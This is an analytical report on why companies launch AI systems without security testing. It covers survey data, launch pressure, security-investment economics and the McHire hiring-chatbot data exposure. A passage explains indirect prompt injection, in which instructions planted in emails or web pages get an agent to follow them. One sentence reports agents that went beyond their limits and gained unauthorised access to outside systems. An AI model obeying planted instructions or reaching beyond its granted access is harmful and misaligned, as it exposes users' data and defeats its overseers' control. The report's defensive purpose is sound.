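### Few people have seen an attack

One security analyst told Kumar and colleagues that the organisation's main threats were malware and targeted phishing emails, and that attacks on models looked "futuristic". Two years later, about half of the practitioners surveyed by Grosse and colleagues rated the chance of an attack on their AI systems in the next 12 months as low or very low, while 17% rated it as high or very high. People who don't expect an attack have little reason to ask for a test. Organisations that had experienced a circumvention had more safeguards.

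Some of this lack of concern was reasonable. Respondents who dismissed poisoning most often reasoned that outsiders couldn't reach the training data. One organisation used only data from clinical studies it ran itself. Such a company may have sensibly decided to test something else, and a survey that counts untested models would wrongly record this as neglect.

The strongest defence of skipping these tests is that attackers have easier routes. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) reports that there is extensive research on attacks against AI but relatively few documented incidents in practice. It says attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen passwords and compromised suppliers to sophisticated attacks tailored to a particular model. If this is right, a security team with one spare month should work on logins and suppliers before testing models.

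The replies that Grosse and colleagues collected mostly support this. They asked the 24 people who had seen a circumvention to describe it.

| What the respondent described | Replies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Possible attack on a model | 5 | Job seekers spamming a system to improve their chances; workers sabotaging the labels on training data |
| Data breach | 6 | Someone gaining access to data they shouldn't have |
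| Other attack on computers or networks | 4 | Intruders using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency |
| Too vague to classify | 9 | "No details" |

Two of the five possible attacks on models were errors in the image recognition of self-driving vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. That leaves three cases among 139 practitioners, or about 2%, and the description of one was vague.

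But people can report only the attacks they notice. None of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed monitored their models for attacks, so they might have mistaken a successful one for an ordinary error. In addition, about a quarter of the respondents to the 2022 survey were academics without industry experience, who had less opportunity to see an attack on a company. The true rate could therefore be well above 2%, though nothing in these studies suggests that attacks on models were as common as phishing.

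The claim about attackers' preferences also rests on older evidence. Pustozerova and colleagues base it on studies from 2023 and 2024, before agents were in wide use. Grosse is an author of both the 2024 study and the 2026 paper. The claim applies to sophisticated attacks, but agents are open to much simpler ones. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent may follow them. The attacker doesn't need to know any mathematics or have access to the training data.

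Reports since then have weakened the defence. Pustozerova and colleagues show that AI incidents are increasing and that many involve language models and agents. They say a significant fraction are security-related. They also list named flaws in widely used products, including EchoLeak in 2025, ShareLeak in Microsoft's Copilot Studio in 2026 and another in GitHub Copilot. A listed flaw shows only that an attack was possible, and incident counts would rise with the use of AI even if each system were no riskier. Still, it is no longer fair to call such attacks "futuristic". Pustozerova and colleagues recommend acting before they become common, because an agent's permissions can make a single successful attack very damaging.

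Attackers' preferences are also irrelevant when no attacker is involved, as in recent cases at OpenAI and Anthropic where agents went beyond their intended limits and gained unauthorised access to outside systems.

At most, the defence justifies putting off tests for elaborate attacks on models that outsiders can hardly reach. It doesn't justify skipping an inventory or a test of access controls, because stolen passwords and compromised suppliers can give an attacker access to an AI system as easily as to any other software.

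## How launch deadlines displace security reviews

A company with trained testers and suitable tools may still launch an AI system before testing its security, because there isn't enough time to test it before the launch date. Much of the evidence comes from two polls that EY published in March and September 2026. EY sells assurance and consulting services, so it benefits when executives worry about skipped reviews.

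### What EY asked about speed

In EY's *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026), 85% of 500 US business leaders put speed to market first, while 15% put vetting first. Atomik Research surveyed them online between 30 January and 17 February. All worked at director level or above in technology organisations with at least 5,000 employees.

The options were more extreme than this suggests. Respondents could prioritise "speed-to-market and iterative innovation" while "managing regulatory and ethical risks as the technology evolves", or they could prioritise "exhaustive pre-launch vetting and total regulatory alignment". The two shares add up to 100%, so respondents apparently had no middle option.

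The 85% figure is too high as a measure of how many companies launch without proper checks, though nobody can say by how much. Suppose a company spends two weeks attacking each new chatbot before launch, repairs what it finds and tests again every quarter. Its director would probably still choose the speed option, since two weeks of testing isn't exhaustive and total regulatory alignment is a lot to promise. A director whose company tests nothing would choose it too. The poll doesn't separate these two kinds of company, and neither option mentions security.

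EY's summary kept the word "exhaustive", but the trade site CIO Dive left it out and reported that 85% were prioritising time-to-market "over AI governance", which the poll didn't ask about.

In December 2026, EY announced nearly the opposite result from another survey. Its headline said executives were putting trust and data control ahead of deployment speed. Leaders may have become more cautious since February. But in December EY described them as accepting slower rollouts to secure proprietary data and govern autonomous systems, and an executive could easily agree to that while still rejecting exhaustive vetting.

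There is also a reasonable case for choosing speed, because some faults appear only when real customers use a system. If a chatbot misstates the returns period, the shop can correct it the next day and honour what the chatbot has already promised. A later correction doesn't help if the chatbot has given out a customer's address, because nobody can take the address back.

Executives in the March poll also reported that 52% of department-level AI initiatives were running without formal approval or oversight. This is a rough estimate, since executives have no obvious way to count projects that nobody submitted for approval. In the same poll, 70% said their organisation managed AI approvals centrally. Both figures could be right if departments send the central office only their larger projects.

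In addition, 78% of the leaders said AI adoption was outpacing their ability to manage its risks. In a survey of 2,000 technology executives by IBM's research institute, 77% said the same, according to EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026). Neither figure shows which checks their companies skip.

*Organizations Overlook AI Risk as Governance Fails to Keep Up* (2026) reports a survey of 3,700 business and IT decision-makers commissioned by the security company Trend Micro. In it, 67% said they had felt pressured to approve AI despite security concerns, though this figure doesn't separate people who felt it once from those who feel it every week. One in seven described the concerns as "extreme" but said the organisation had overridden them to keep pace with competitors and internal demand. That is about 14% of all respondents if it refers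 to everyone surveyed, or 10% if it refers only to those who had felt pressured. Trend Micro sells protection against these risks, but even 10% would be a lot of companies going ahead despite a serious warning.

### How many companies bypass their own reviews

EY (2026) published its second poll on 15 September. In *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*, Neely (2026), a consultant on AI governance, describes the respondents as 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies valued above $1 billion. Neely and EconoTimes both report the figures for policies and bypassed reviews. The table's other two figures come from Neely's summary.

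| Result | Share | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Had a formal AI governance policy | 98% | Whether staff follow it |
| Knew that the company had bypassed governance to deploy faster | 47% | How often, and which checks it skipped |
| Could not detect unauthorised AI agents in their own systems | 26% | Whether the other companies' detection works |
| Found problems through formal assurance reviews | 92% of those that held them | How serious the problems were |

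Only 2% of the companies in EY's sample had no policy, so at least 45% must have had both a policy and a known bypass. A written policy evidently doesn't prevent bypasses. ISACA found a formal, comprehensive policy at only 38% of organisations, but EY sampled only large public companies, which have more lawyers and more to explain to investors.

Gonzalez (2026), in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*, reports that 47% of respondents know their organisation has bypassed its governance processes, and Neely adds that this happened "at some point". The figure doesn't measure how often companies skip reviews, since a company that launched 200 systems and skipped one review would count the same as a company that skipped all 200. The skipped step might have been a security test or a signature on a form. Some respondents may also not have heard about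 a bypass, which would make the true share higher. With only 202 respondents, chance alone could move the figure by about seven points either way.

The 92% is also easy to misread as the share of unreviewed systems that had something wrong with them. Neely seems to be counting companies rather than reviews, so a company that held ten reviews would be included even if only one of them found a problem. If each review independently had a 22% chance of finding a problem, about 92% of companies with ten reviews would have found at least one. Companies may also choose their riskiest projects for formal review, so the reviewed systems may not be typical of those that skipped it.

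Still, these reviews later changed decisions about deployment, according to Neely. If some of the skipped reviews would have done the same, companies launched systems that they would otherwise have changed or held back.

Even a review done on time can miss the main danger. In the poll, 91% of companies were piloting or deploying agents, and roughly half of these had not updated their governance to cover agents' risks. Their reviewers may be using questions designed to check a chatbot's answers, even though the new system can also issue refunds.

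Thirty-six percent of the companies had already had an AI incident with material negative effects. Neither Neely nor EconoTimes reports whether these were the same companies that bypassed reviews, so the figures don't show that bypassing reviews led to the incidents.

### How a review loses to a date

A launch deadline can displace a security review without anyone deciding that security is unimportant. Suppose the web team at Northmoor, an invented furniture shop, started work on the October version of its chatbot on Monday 17 August. The plan allowed six weeks for building it and two weeks for a security test before the launch on Monday 12 October, the first day of an advertising campaign.

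The building work took eight working days longer than planned, a 27% overrun, and finished on Wednesday 7 October. The security test came last and the launch date didn't move, so the overrun cut the test from ten working days to two, a loss of 80%.

Starting the security review earlier would help. A tester who saw the plan in August could have asked why the chatbot needed access to every customer's orders, and the team could have restricted that access before writing any code. But some testing has to come late, since a test of an unfinished version may not apply to the version customers use.

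On 8 October, the head of customer service has to decide whether to postpone the launch. If the launch is delayed, Northmoor would clearly have to move the campaign, disappoint the chief executive and lose some of the savings it expected from the new version. The test could prevent a leak, but no one at Northmoor would be able to point to a leak that never happened.

Managers can then learn the wrong lesson from experience. If Northmoor skips the test and nobody asks about a stranger's order for six months, the decision looks sensible, and the next manager with a late project can cite it. If the testers instead get their ten days and find the fault, the web team repairs it, and most colleagues remember that the launch was late. Few practitioners have seen an attack on an AI system, so managers may have no bad experience to correct that lesson.

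A company can make the benefit of reviews easier to see by recording what each one found and what the team changed as a result. Neely suggests executives ask when a review last changed a decision to deploy, and warns that the answer "never" is a sign that the company's record is untested rather than clean. At Northmoor, an entry such as "found that the chatbot could open any customer's order" would give the next manager a reason to wait.

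### Who can stop a launch

If Northmoor's tester objects to the launch on 8 October, whether the objection makes any difference depends partly on the tester's authority. In EY's March poll, half of the respondents said AI governance or ethics leaders had full independent authority to halt high-priority or revenue-generating projects that fail "established safety and ethical guardrails", while 42% said a halt required the board or chief executive to intervene or approve it.

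A security reviewer who needs the chief executive's approval to halt a launch still has some power. Halting an important product affects the whole company, and there is a good argument that the decision belongs to someone who answers for both its revenue and its security. But getting a decision from the head of a company with 5,000 employees takes time. If the launch goes ahead unless someone stops it, a reviewer with two days left may not get a reply before the product launches.

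Boards may already have committed to AI projects before a security review raises concerns. In Grant Thornton's *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026), three in four boards had approved major AI investments, but 48% had not set expectations for AI governance. A reviewer who appeals to such a board is asking it to delay a project it has funded, and has no agreed standard to cite. Senior executives may also be less sympathetic than junior staff. In a survey covered by Digiworld's *The rising risks of shadow AI in the workplace*, 69% of senior executives prioritised speed over security, a higher share than among junior staff.

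Full authority may not be enough either. The power that EY asked about applies to projects that fail the company's guardrails, and a project that skipped its security test hasn't failed anything. The reviewer has only a suspicion and an empty field in the inventory to justify holding back a finished product. A company could solve this by treating a missing test as a failed one and keeping the system switched off until a tester has signed off on it. The project manager would then have a reason to protect the time for testing. Authority also doesn't help with projects that never reach the reviewer, such as the department-level initiatives that were running without formal approval.

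Weak reviewers could plausibly lead to skipped reviews, but EY's two polls don't test that idea. EY asked about authority in one poll and about bypasses in the other, with different groups of respondents, so the results can't show whether companies with more powerful reviewers bypass fewer reviews. The respondents were also business leaders in general, who may not know how a reviewer's authority works in practice. Some reviewers may have the power to stop a launch but never dare to use it.

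### Whether governance slows companies down

Investing in governance speeds companies up, according to Tom Puthiyamadam, who runs the advisory business at the accounting and consulting firm Grant Thornton. He says in the firm's report that this investment makes leaders confident enough to expand their use of AI. By contrast, if reviews and deadlines compete for time, companies with more governance should launch more slowly.

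Grant Thornton surveyed 950 senior business leaders between 23 February and 18 March 2026. Among organisations still piloting AI, 7% were very confident that they could pass an independent audit of their AI governance within 90 days, compared with 74% of those that had fully integrated AI. The fully integrated organisations were also more likely to report revenue growth from AI (58%, compared with 15% of those still piloting it).

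These figures don't measure speed, so a company that took eight years to integrate AI fully would count as a success, while a fast-moving company that started a pilot last month would not. The order of events is also unknown. Good governance may have helped companies integrate AI, or companies may have built their governance after they had many systems and the money to look after them.

Grant Thornton claims that the groups in its report are "the same organizations at different stages", but it surveyed respondents only once, so it was comparing different organisations. It also measured confidence about an audit, not the result of one. Confidence may grow with experience much faster than the practices that would justify it, which hardly grew in Deloitte's 2019 survey.

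The best-known figure on the opposite effect, governance slowing AI projects, comes from OneTrust, which sells AI governance software. In June and July 2026, OneTrust and Sapio Research surveyed 1,200 senior decision-makers at organisations with annual revenue of at least $100 million. According to EconoTimes, 96% said governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI initiative in the previous year.

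The 96% figure doesn't show that governance slows companies down overall. A company counted if governance had "complicated" just one initiative in a year, and a single form that took an afternoon to complete could have been enough. The figure also includes worthwhile delays. Northmoor would have counted too if it had postponed its launch by two weeks and found the fault in its chatbot.

Other sellers blame either too much governance or too little. Zapier, which sells software for automating office work, surveyed 200 technical leaders and practitioners for *The ultimate enterprise AI governance report*. Transcend, which sells software for controlling how companies use data, surveyed 228 IT and business leaders, according to MarTech Series' *81% of Enterprises Report AI Initiatives Delayed, Scaled Back, or Abandoned*.

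| Firm | Its conclusion | What it sells |
|---|---|---|
| Grant Thornton | Companies that invest in governance move faster | Advice on governance |
| OneTrust | Governance requirements slowed or complicated an initiative at 96% of organisations | Software for managing governance |
| Zapier | Governance by manual reviews and central boards is now the biggest barrier to AI across an organisation | Software for automating work |
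| Transcend | Gaps in governance and data permissions delayed, shrank or ended initiatives at 81% of enterprises | Software for controlling data use |

Each firm's conclusion fits what it sells, which probably influenced the questions but doesn't make the figures false. Small differences in wording can also reverse the meaning. Grant Thornton reports that 46% of leaders named "governance and compliance failures" as a leading cause of disappointing AI results, which suggests that they had too little governance. Journal of Accountancy's *AI and governance issues* describes the same answer as governance or compliance *barriers*, which could mean that governance got in the way.

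In October 2025, EY said that organisations with real-time monitoring and oversight committees were far more likely to report improved revenue growth and cost savings. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) covers a later survey of 1,754 business and government leaders, of whom only 6%, or about 105, had monitoring, detection and recovery controls across most or all of their agents. Neither survey shows that the controls caused the savings, because well-run companies may be better at both controls and cost-cutting.

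None of this research establishes causation in either direction. To test for it, a company could randomly assign similar projects to a short or a full review, then compare how long each took to launch and how many faults appeared afterwards. It would also need to follow later projects, because a review may delay one launch but speed up the next. For example, once Northmoor has a tested way to limit which orders a chatbot can open, its next chatbot can reuse it without a long investigation. Grant Thornton could therefore be right about a company's pace over several years, and OneTrust about individual projects.

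How a company designs its reviews probably matters more than how much governance it has. Grant Thornton concedes that central review bodies get overwhelmed as AI projects multiply, which slows the business without reducing risk. A shop assistant's spelling checker doesn't need to wait in the same review queue as a chatbot with access to every customer's address.

A slow review queue can also weaken security by leading employees to use unapproved AI tools. In OneTrust's survey, 33% of respondents had seen this happen because approved tools or processes weren't available quickly enough. In the survey Digiworld covered, 63% of employees thought it acceptable to use AI tools without IT oversight if their company hadn't approved an alternative, and 21% believed their employer would overlook unapproved tools as long as the work was done on time. In EY's March poll, 45% of the technology leaders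 reported a confirmed or suspected leak of sensitive data through employees' use of unauthorised AI tools. For low-risk tools, a one-day review that staff use may protect a company better than a six-week review they avoid, and it would leave testers more time for systems like Northmoor's chatbot.

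## When skipping a security test pays the company

A company can make more money by launching an AI system without a security test if delaying the launch would cost more than the test would save and other people would bear most of the harm from a leak. Researchers have studied this kind of decision since the early 2000s, mostly in ordinary computer security, but much of their work also applies to AI.

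### The Gordon-Loeb model

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) gives a well-known way to calculate how much a company should spend on protecting a set of information, such as a customer list. The calculation starts from the expected loss, which is the probability of an incident multiplied by its cost. For example, a 10% chance of losing $1 million is an expected loss of $100,000.

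| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| λ | Loss if a breach happens | $500,000 |
| t | Probability that someone attempts a breach | 80% |
| L | Potential loss, t × λ | $400,000 |
| v | Probability that an attempt succeeds if the company spends nothing more | 50% |
| z | Extra spending on security | For the company to choose |
| S(z, v) | Probability that an attempt succeeds after the company spends z | v ÷ (1 + z/$100,000) |

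Without extra spending, the expected loss in this example is v × L, or $200,000. Spending z brings a net benefit of (v − S(z, v)) × L − z, which is the reduction in expected loss minus the money spent. Gordon and Loeb assume that more spending always lowers the risk, but each extra dollar lowers it less than the one before. The company should therefore stop spending when the last dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar. In symbols, −S′(z) × L = 1, where S′(z) is the change in the probability of a successful attempt per extra dollar.

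In the example, the best amount to spend is $41,421, or 20.7% of the expected loss. This lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds from 50% to about 35% and leaves the company about $17,200 better off. Spending $100,000 would lower the chance to 25%, but the company would be no better off because it would save only as much as it spent.

Gordon and Loeb studied two families of formulas for S. One generalizes the formula in the table. The other is S = v^(αz+1), where α measures how much protection a dollar buys. They proved that for both families, the best amount to spend is always below 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss, and it is often much lower.

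In the second family, with the same potential loss of $400,000 and the same α as in the example, a company should spend nothing on protection if the chance of a successful attempt is below about 10% or above about 70%. The information is already fairly safe below 10%, and an affordable amount of protection hardly helps above 70%. A company could use this result to justify leaving a very insecure chatbot untested, but the Gordon-Loeb model doesn't include the option of switching the chatbot off, which may be the best choice.

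### Counterexamples to the 37% limit

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the limit applied to every formula that met their assumptions. Willemson showed in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* that it doesn't. He considered threats that a company can remove completely by spending a fixed sum, and found cases where the best amount to spend is close to 50% of the expected loss. He then adjusted the formula slightly so that it still met the original assumptions. After relaxing one technical assumption about how smoothly the risk falls, he found cases close to 100%, where the company gains almost nothing because it spends nearly as much as it saves.

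Lelarge (2012) proved in *Coordination in Network Security Games* that the 37% limit holds for any formula in which each extra dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining risk as the previous dollar, or a smaller one. That condition is plausible for a company that can choose among many independent protections and buys the most effective ones first. It is less plausible for a fault like the one in Northmoor's chatbot, where a single repair to the order database would stop the chatbot from opening strangers' orders.

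Gordon and Loeb treat the probability of an attempted attack as fixed, whatever the company does. In *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), the attacker also weighs costs against gains, and the defender may do best to spend as much as the entire potential loss. A small change in the system's initial vulnerability can also move the best amount from nothing to enough for full protection.

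The 37% limit is therefore not a good reason to refuse a particular security test. The limit also depends on the company being able to add protection in small steps without a fixed cost. A test that delays a launch has a large fixed cost, because the company loses the same weeks of sales no matter how much the testers find.

### What a four-week delay costs

Gordon and Loeb say they leave out timing, including any advantage from being first to market. An invented example shows how much timing can matter. A company has finished an AI product that will earn $200,000 a week after costs. A security test costs $150,000 and would delay the launch by four weeks. Without the test, there is a 10% chance of an incident that costs the company $5 million. Testing the product and fixing what the testers find would cut that chance to 5%.

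The test cuts the expected loss from $500,000 to $250,000. It costs $150,000, so the company would gain $100,000 by running it if it caused no delay. The test would also pass the 37% rule, because $150,000 is less than $184,000, or about 37% of the original expected loss. But the delay costs another $800,000, which brings the total cost to $950,000. The company is therefore $700,000 better off if it skips the test.

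After paying for the test, the company has $100,000 of savings left to cover a delay. That is half a week's earnings, so the test pays only if it delays the launch by less than half a week. A company that tests while it is still building the product may avoid the delay and pay only the $150,000 for the test, which would make it a good investment even if the same test would lose money in the launch month.

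The $800,000 estimate is accurate only if the company never recovers those four weeks of earnings. This is realistic if a new version will replace the product on a fixed date. But if the product will sell for five years after launch, whenever that is, the company earns the same money a month later and loses little more than the interest. Project managers who treat all delayed earnings as lost will overstate the cost of testing.

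### When other people bear the loss

An incident may also harm people who have no say in whether the company runs the test. If an AI product leaks home addresses, customers may face fraud or stalking, and the company may never compensate them. Suppose the incident in the example would cause $20 million of harm to others, on top of the company's $5 million loss.

| | Company's own costs and savings | Including harm to others |
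|---|---|---|
| Loss if the incident happens | $5 million | $25 million |
| Expected loss avoided by the test | $250,000 | $1.25 million |
| Cost of the test | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Cost of the delay | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| Result of testing | $700,000 loss | $300,000 gain |

Counting the $20 million of harm to outsiders, the test is worth $300,000 more than it costs, but the company still loses $700,000 by running it. Economists call harm to outsiders a negative externality, and it leads companies to spend too little on prevention even when they calculate correctly. The test breaks even for this company when its total loss from an incident is $19 million, so a court or regulator would have to make it pay for at least $14 million of the harm to outsiders.

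The second column is only approximate, because the public's loss from a delay differs from the company's. Some customers will buy from a competitor during those four weeks, so part of the company's lost earnings goes to another business. Other customers may have no good alternative and lose something the company's accounts don't show.

Some evidence from banking suggests that who pays for fraud affects security. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) describes an earlier study of fraud at cash machines. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's complaint had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove that the bank was wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there became careless and suffered waves of fraud. US banks had much less fraud, and they spent less on security but used the money more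 effectively. The countries differed in other ways too, so liability may not explain the whole gap. Still, the comparison suggests that making companies liable can change how much they spend on security and improve how they spend it.

Harm can also spread between companies, since attackers may use one company's compromised system to reach another's. Lelarge modelled a network where each participant's protection also helps the others, and found that participants always invest less than would be best for the group. Sometimes a participant has less reason to invest when more of the others do, because their precautions already reduce its risk. A company might similarly skip a test because it expects its supplier's other customers to have found any serious flaw.

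### What an inventory saves

Companies rarely decide whether to test just one system. Suppose a company runs 100 AI systems and a security test costs $150,000 per system. Testing all of them would cost $15 million, while listing all 100 at $2,000 each and testing the ten riskiest would cost $1.7 million. Neither option would delay a launch, because the systems are already in use.

Whether $1.7 million is well spent depends on how much of the risk those ten systems carry. Suppose testing would cut the company's expected loss by $250,000 for each of the ten and by $20,000 for each of the other 90.

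| Choice | Cost | Expected loss avoided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test all 100 | $15 million | $4.3 million | $10.7 million loss |
| Test ten chosen at random | $1.5 million | $430,000 on average | $1.07 million loss |
| List all 100 and test the ten riskiest | $1.7 million | $2.5 million | $800,000 gain |

Testing all its AI may therefore be too expensive for a company, but testing none of it could still be a mistake. Without an inventory of its AI systems, the company may not be able to tell which tests are worth paying for.

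Comparing the list with choosing at random overstates the list's value, because managers usually know about some of the riskiest systems already. The company gains a net $100,000 from each risky system it tests, so the $200,000 list pays for itself once it leads the company to test two risky systems it would otherwise have missed. The list must also record each system's permissions, or the company may rank the systems wrongly.

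A company also needs an inventory to use the Gordon-Loeb model. In *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a guide to using the model, the company first puts a value on each of its information sets. It then estimates how likely each set is to be breached, combines the two figures in a grid, and spends more on security wherever an extra dollar would save more than a dollar.

The guide's hypothetical manufacturer increases its security spending $1 million at a time. It spends $4 million on a $100 million database with a 20% chance of a breach, but only $3 million on an equally valuable one with an 80% chance. The guide assumes that the more vulnerable database is easier to fix, so the first $3 million removes nearly all of its risk. Ranking systems by risk alone can therefore misdirect the budget, and a company should also consider how much a test or repair would reduce that risk.

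### Why buyers can't see security

A supplier might still pay for testing if customers rewarded it with higher prices or more orders, but customers usually can't tell which suppliers deserve the reward. Anderson explains the problem with an example based on the economist George Akerlof's work on used cars. A town has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Sellers know which are which, but buyers don't, so buyers offer the average of $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price. Once buyers realise that only bad cars are on offer, the price falls to $1,000.

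Two chatbots may both answer questions well in a demonstration, and both suppliers may promise that customer data is safe. If one supplier charges more because it tests its product thoroughly, a buyer can't easily check whether the higher price buys better security. The buyer chooses the cheaper chatbot, which gives the careful supplier a reason to stop testing.

Buyers' difficulty in judging quality may be a bigger problem for security than for other kinds of quality. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) describes an experiment that simulates a market of good and bad AI systems and varies how much buyers know about them. Buyers who get no information about quality can still learn by using the systems repeatedly. That works for accuracy, since a shop soon notices if its chatbot gets the returns period wrong. But a chatbot with a missing access control may answer correctly for a year before someone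 asks for another customer's order and gets it.

A certificate from an outside evaluator could help buyers, but it matters who pays the evaluator. The US government carried out the evaluations and relied on the results under an older scheme for government computers, while suppliers paid for evaluations under the later international scheme, the Common Criteria. Anderson argues that this led suppliers to look for the evaluator who would ask the fewest questions or charge the least. He found the result unsatisfactory in all of the roughly six disputed cases he had been involved in. Disputed cases are likely to be worse than average, but AI suppliers face the same temptation whenever they choose and pay their own auditors.

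Anderson observes in *Economics* (2020), a chapter of his textbook on security engineering, that software companies tend to search for subtle security flaws only if their customers demand it, because the search can delay a product by months. A large customer such as a bank can demand a test report, send its own testers or refuse to sign the contract. Small customers rarely have that influence, so a furniture shop renting a chatbot will probably have to accept what the supplier tells it.

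### Why the first seller may win

For some suppliers, a four-week delay could cost far more than four weeks of earnings. Anderson gives three reasons why one company often comes to dominate a software market:

- A product may become more useful as more people use it, partly because other companies build add-ons for it.
- Software is expensive to develop but cheap to copy, so a company with many customers can charge less than a new competitor.
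- Customers who have trained their staff and converted their files find it expensive to switch.

An early lead can therefore grow, and a supplier may benefit from releasing an insecure product and improving it later. Anderson describes this as Microsoft's approach in the 1990s, "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and calls it perfectly rational in such a race. Security could even slow a supplier down, because strict access controls make work harder for the developers whose add-ons attract customers. Microsoft made a serious effort to improve security later, after it dominated the market and customers were complaining. According to Anderson, Bill Gates stopped development in 2003 until all the engineers had taken a course in secure coding.

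Suppose the four-week delay in the invented example also raised the chance of losing a $50 million market to a rival by two percentage points. That would add $1 million to the cost of testing, bringing it to $1.95 million. Even a company that paid for all the harm it caused would then skip the test, since the test reduces the expected loss by only $1.25 million. But the rival would gain most of what this company lost, so the public has much less reason than the company to care which of them wins. Competition for a market can therefore make skipping a test profitable without making it worthwhile for society.

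This argument fits companies that sell AI platforms better than companies that only use AI. Launching a chatbot two weeks early would not make Northmoor dominant in the furniture market. Even among platforms, the first seller doesn't always win. Facebook, for example, overtook Myspace, which had started earlier. A supplier may also lose its lead if an early security failure drives customers away before they are locked in.

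### Where the calculation can mislead

The probabilities are the least reliable numbers in any such calculation. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that there is no simple way to estimate how likely an attack is or how likely it is to succeed. In the invented example, even a test that cut the chance of an incident from 10% to zero would save only $500,000, less than its $950,000 cost. But if the true chance were 40% and the test halved it, the test would save $1 million and be worth running. A company that has never noticed an attack on its AI can't easily tell whether the chance is 10% or 40%, so a manager who wants to launch can choose the lower figure.

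The example also allows for only one incident. If the product ran for four years and the test reduced the chance of a $5 million loss from 10% to 5% each year, the total expected saving would be about $1 million, slightly more than the cost of the test and the delay. That assumes the product hardly changes, since a new model or new permissions could make the test out of date. A company that prepares for one incident a year could also suffer several in a month if attackers share a method that works. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends the original Gordon-Loeb calculation to attacks that arrive in bursts.

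The cost of lost trust is also hard to estimate. In his 2020 chapter, Anderson summarises research by Alessandro Acquisti and colleagues on how breaches affect share prices. A single breach tends to cause a small fall in the share price that disappears after a week or so, while a second can damage investors' confidence for longer. A company with a clean record may therefore expect one incident to do little lasting harm to its share price. But share prices reflect only how investors react, and the company may lose more money from customers who leave quietly. Anderson also notes that companies often ignore a growing problem until it reaches the news, then spend heavily for a year or two.

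The person who decides whether to test may have different interests from the company. Gordon and Loeb did not model conflicts between senior managers and the head of security. Suppose the test in the example would delay the launch by only two working days, at a cost of $80,000. The company would then gain $20,000 from testing. But a project manager who would lose a $10,000 bonus for missing the launch date, and who expects to be in another job before any leak is discovered, still has a reason to skip the test. A head of security who gets blamed for every leak but gets no credit for sales may instead demand tests that cost more than they save.

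EY's polls found that many companies had bypassed their own reviews, but did not show whether anyone had compared the costs first. Some of those companies may have made a reasonable decision for their shareholders. In others, a manager who had promised a launch date may have skipped a test that would have paid for itself. A company could make this less likely by paying the launch bonus only after the security test is complete, provided the project manager doesn't choose the tester.

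## The forgotten test account in McDonald's AI hiring system

In June 2025, the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry found a real system with nearly the same fault as Northmoor's invented chatbot. McHire is a recruitment website where McDonald's job applicants talk to a chatbot called Olivia. The software company Paradox.ai built it, and 90% of McDonald's franchisees use it, according to the researchers' write-up on ian.sh, *Would you like an IDOR with that?* Paradox hadn't skipped every check, since it had passed security audits and run penetration tests, in which testers try to break into a system.

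### How the researchers got in

Carroll and Curry became curious after reading complaints on Reddit about Olivia's nonsensical answers. They applied for a job at their local McDonald's, told Olivia which shifts they could work and took a personality test. They also typed instructions meant to manipulate the chatbot, but it seemed to have only a fixed set of replies.

They then tried the login page for restaurant owners. It directed McDonald's users to single sign-on, a central login for many services, but had a smaller link for Paradox's own team. Carroll and Curry entered 123456 as both the username and the password and became administrators of a test restaurant whose only employees worked for Paradox.

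So far the researchers had seen no applicants' data. They applied for a job at the test restaurant and viewed the application from the restaurant's side, where McHire retrieved it by an ID number, about 64,185,742. When they requested a lower number, they got another applicant's personal details. The data available this way included names, email addresses, phone numbers, addresses, applicants' answers, and a token that would let them log in as the applicant and read the chat.

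The review took a few hours. Carroll and Curry told both companies at 5:46 pm Eastern time on 30 June, and by 7:31 pm the password no longer worked. Paradox confirmed at 10:18 pm on 1 July that it had resolved the problems. In its *Responsible Security Update* (2025), dated 9 July, Paradox wrote that it had resolved them within a few hours of hearing about them. Both accounts may be right, because Paradox sent the confirmation only after the researchers asked for an update.

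### An old password and a missing check

The first fault was an old test account whose password Paradox had never changed, even though it had tightened its password rules since creating the account. The company told the security news site Krebs on Security (2025) that it had required its partners to use single sign-on with a second proof of identity since 2020. But five years later, the test account still needed only a password.

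The second fault was that McHire didn't check whose applicants a restaurant user was allowed to see, so any logged-in user could open any record by changing the record number. Security specialists call this an insecure direct object reference, or IDOR. *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and American and Australian partners, recommends checking permission on every request for sensitive data. It also recommends replacing guessable record numbers with long random ones, which are harder to guess, though the permission check is still necessary.

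The missing check was the more serious fault because, even if Paradox had closed the test account, people with ordinary restaurant accounts could still have opened strangers' applications. With the check in place, anyone who guessed the test account's password would probably have seen little more than a pretend restaurant.

### Up to 64 million records, five people's details

News reports put the number of exposed applications at up to 64 million. That figure comes from the ID number of the researchers' own test application, and nobody has published a count of the people affected. If McHire numbered its records consecutively from one, it held about 64 million, but the number of people could be smaller because one person can apply several times. Paradox also wrote that most of the chat records had no link to a candidate and contained no personal data. If so, fewer than about 32 million records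 contained personal data.

Carroll and Curry downloaded seven records to confirm the fault. Five contained the names, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses of candidates in the United States, and the other two contained no personal data. This doesn't contradict Paradox's account, because even if only half of all records held personal data, a random sample of seven would include at least five such records about 23% of the time.

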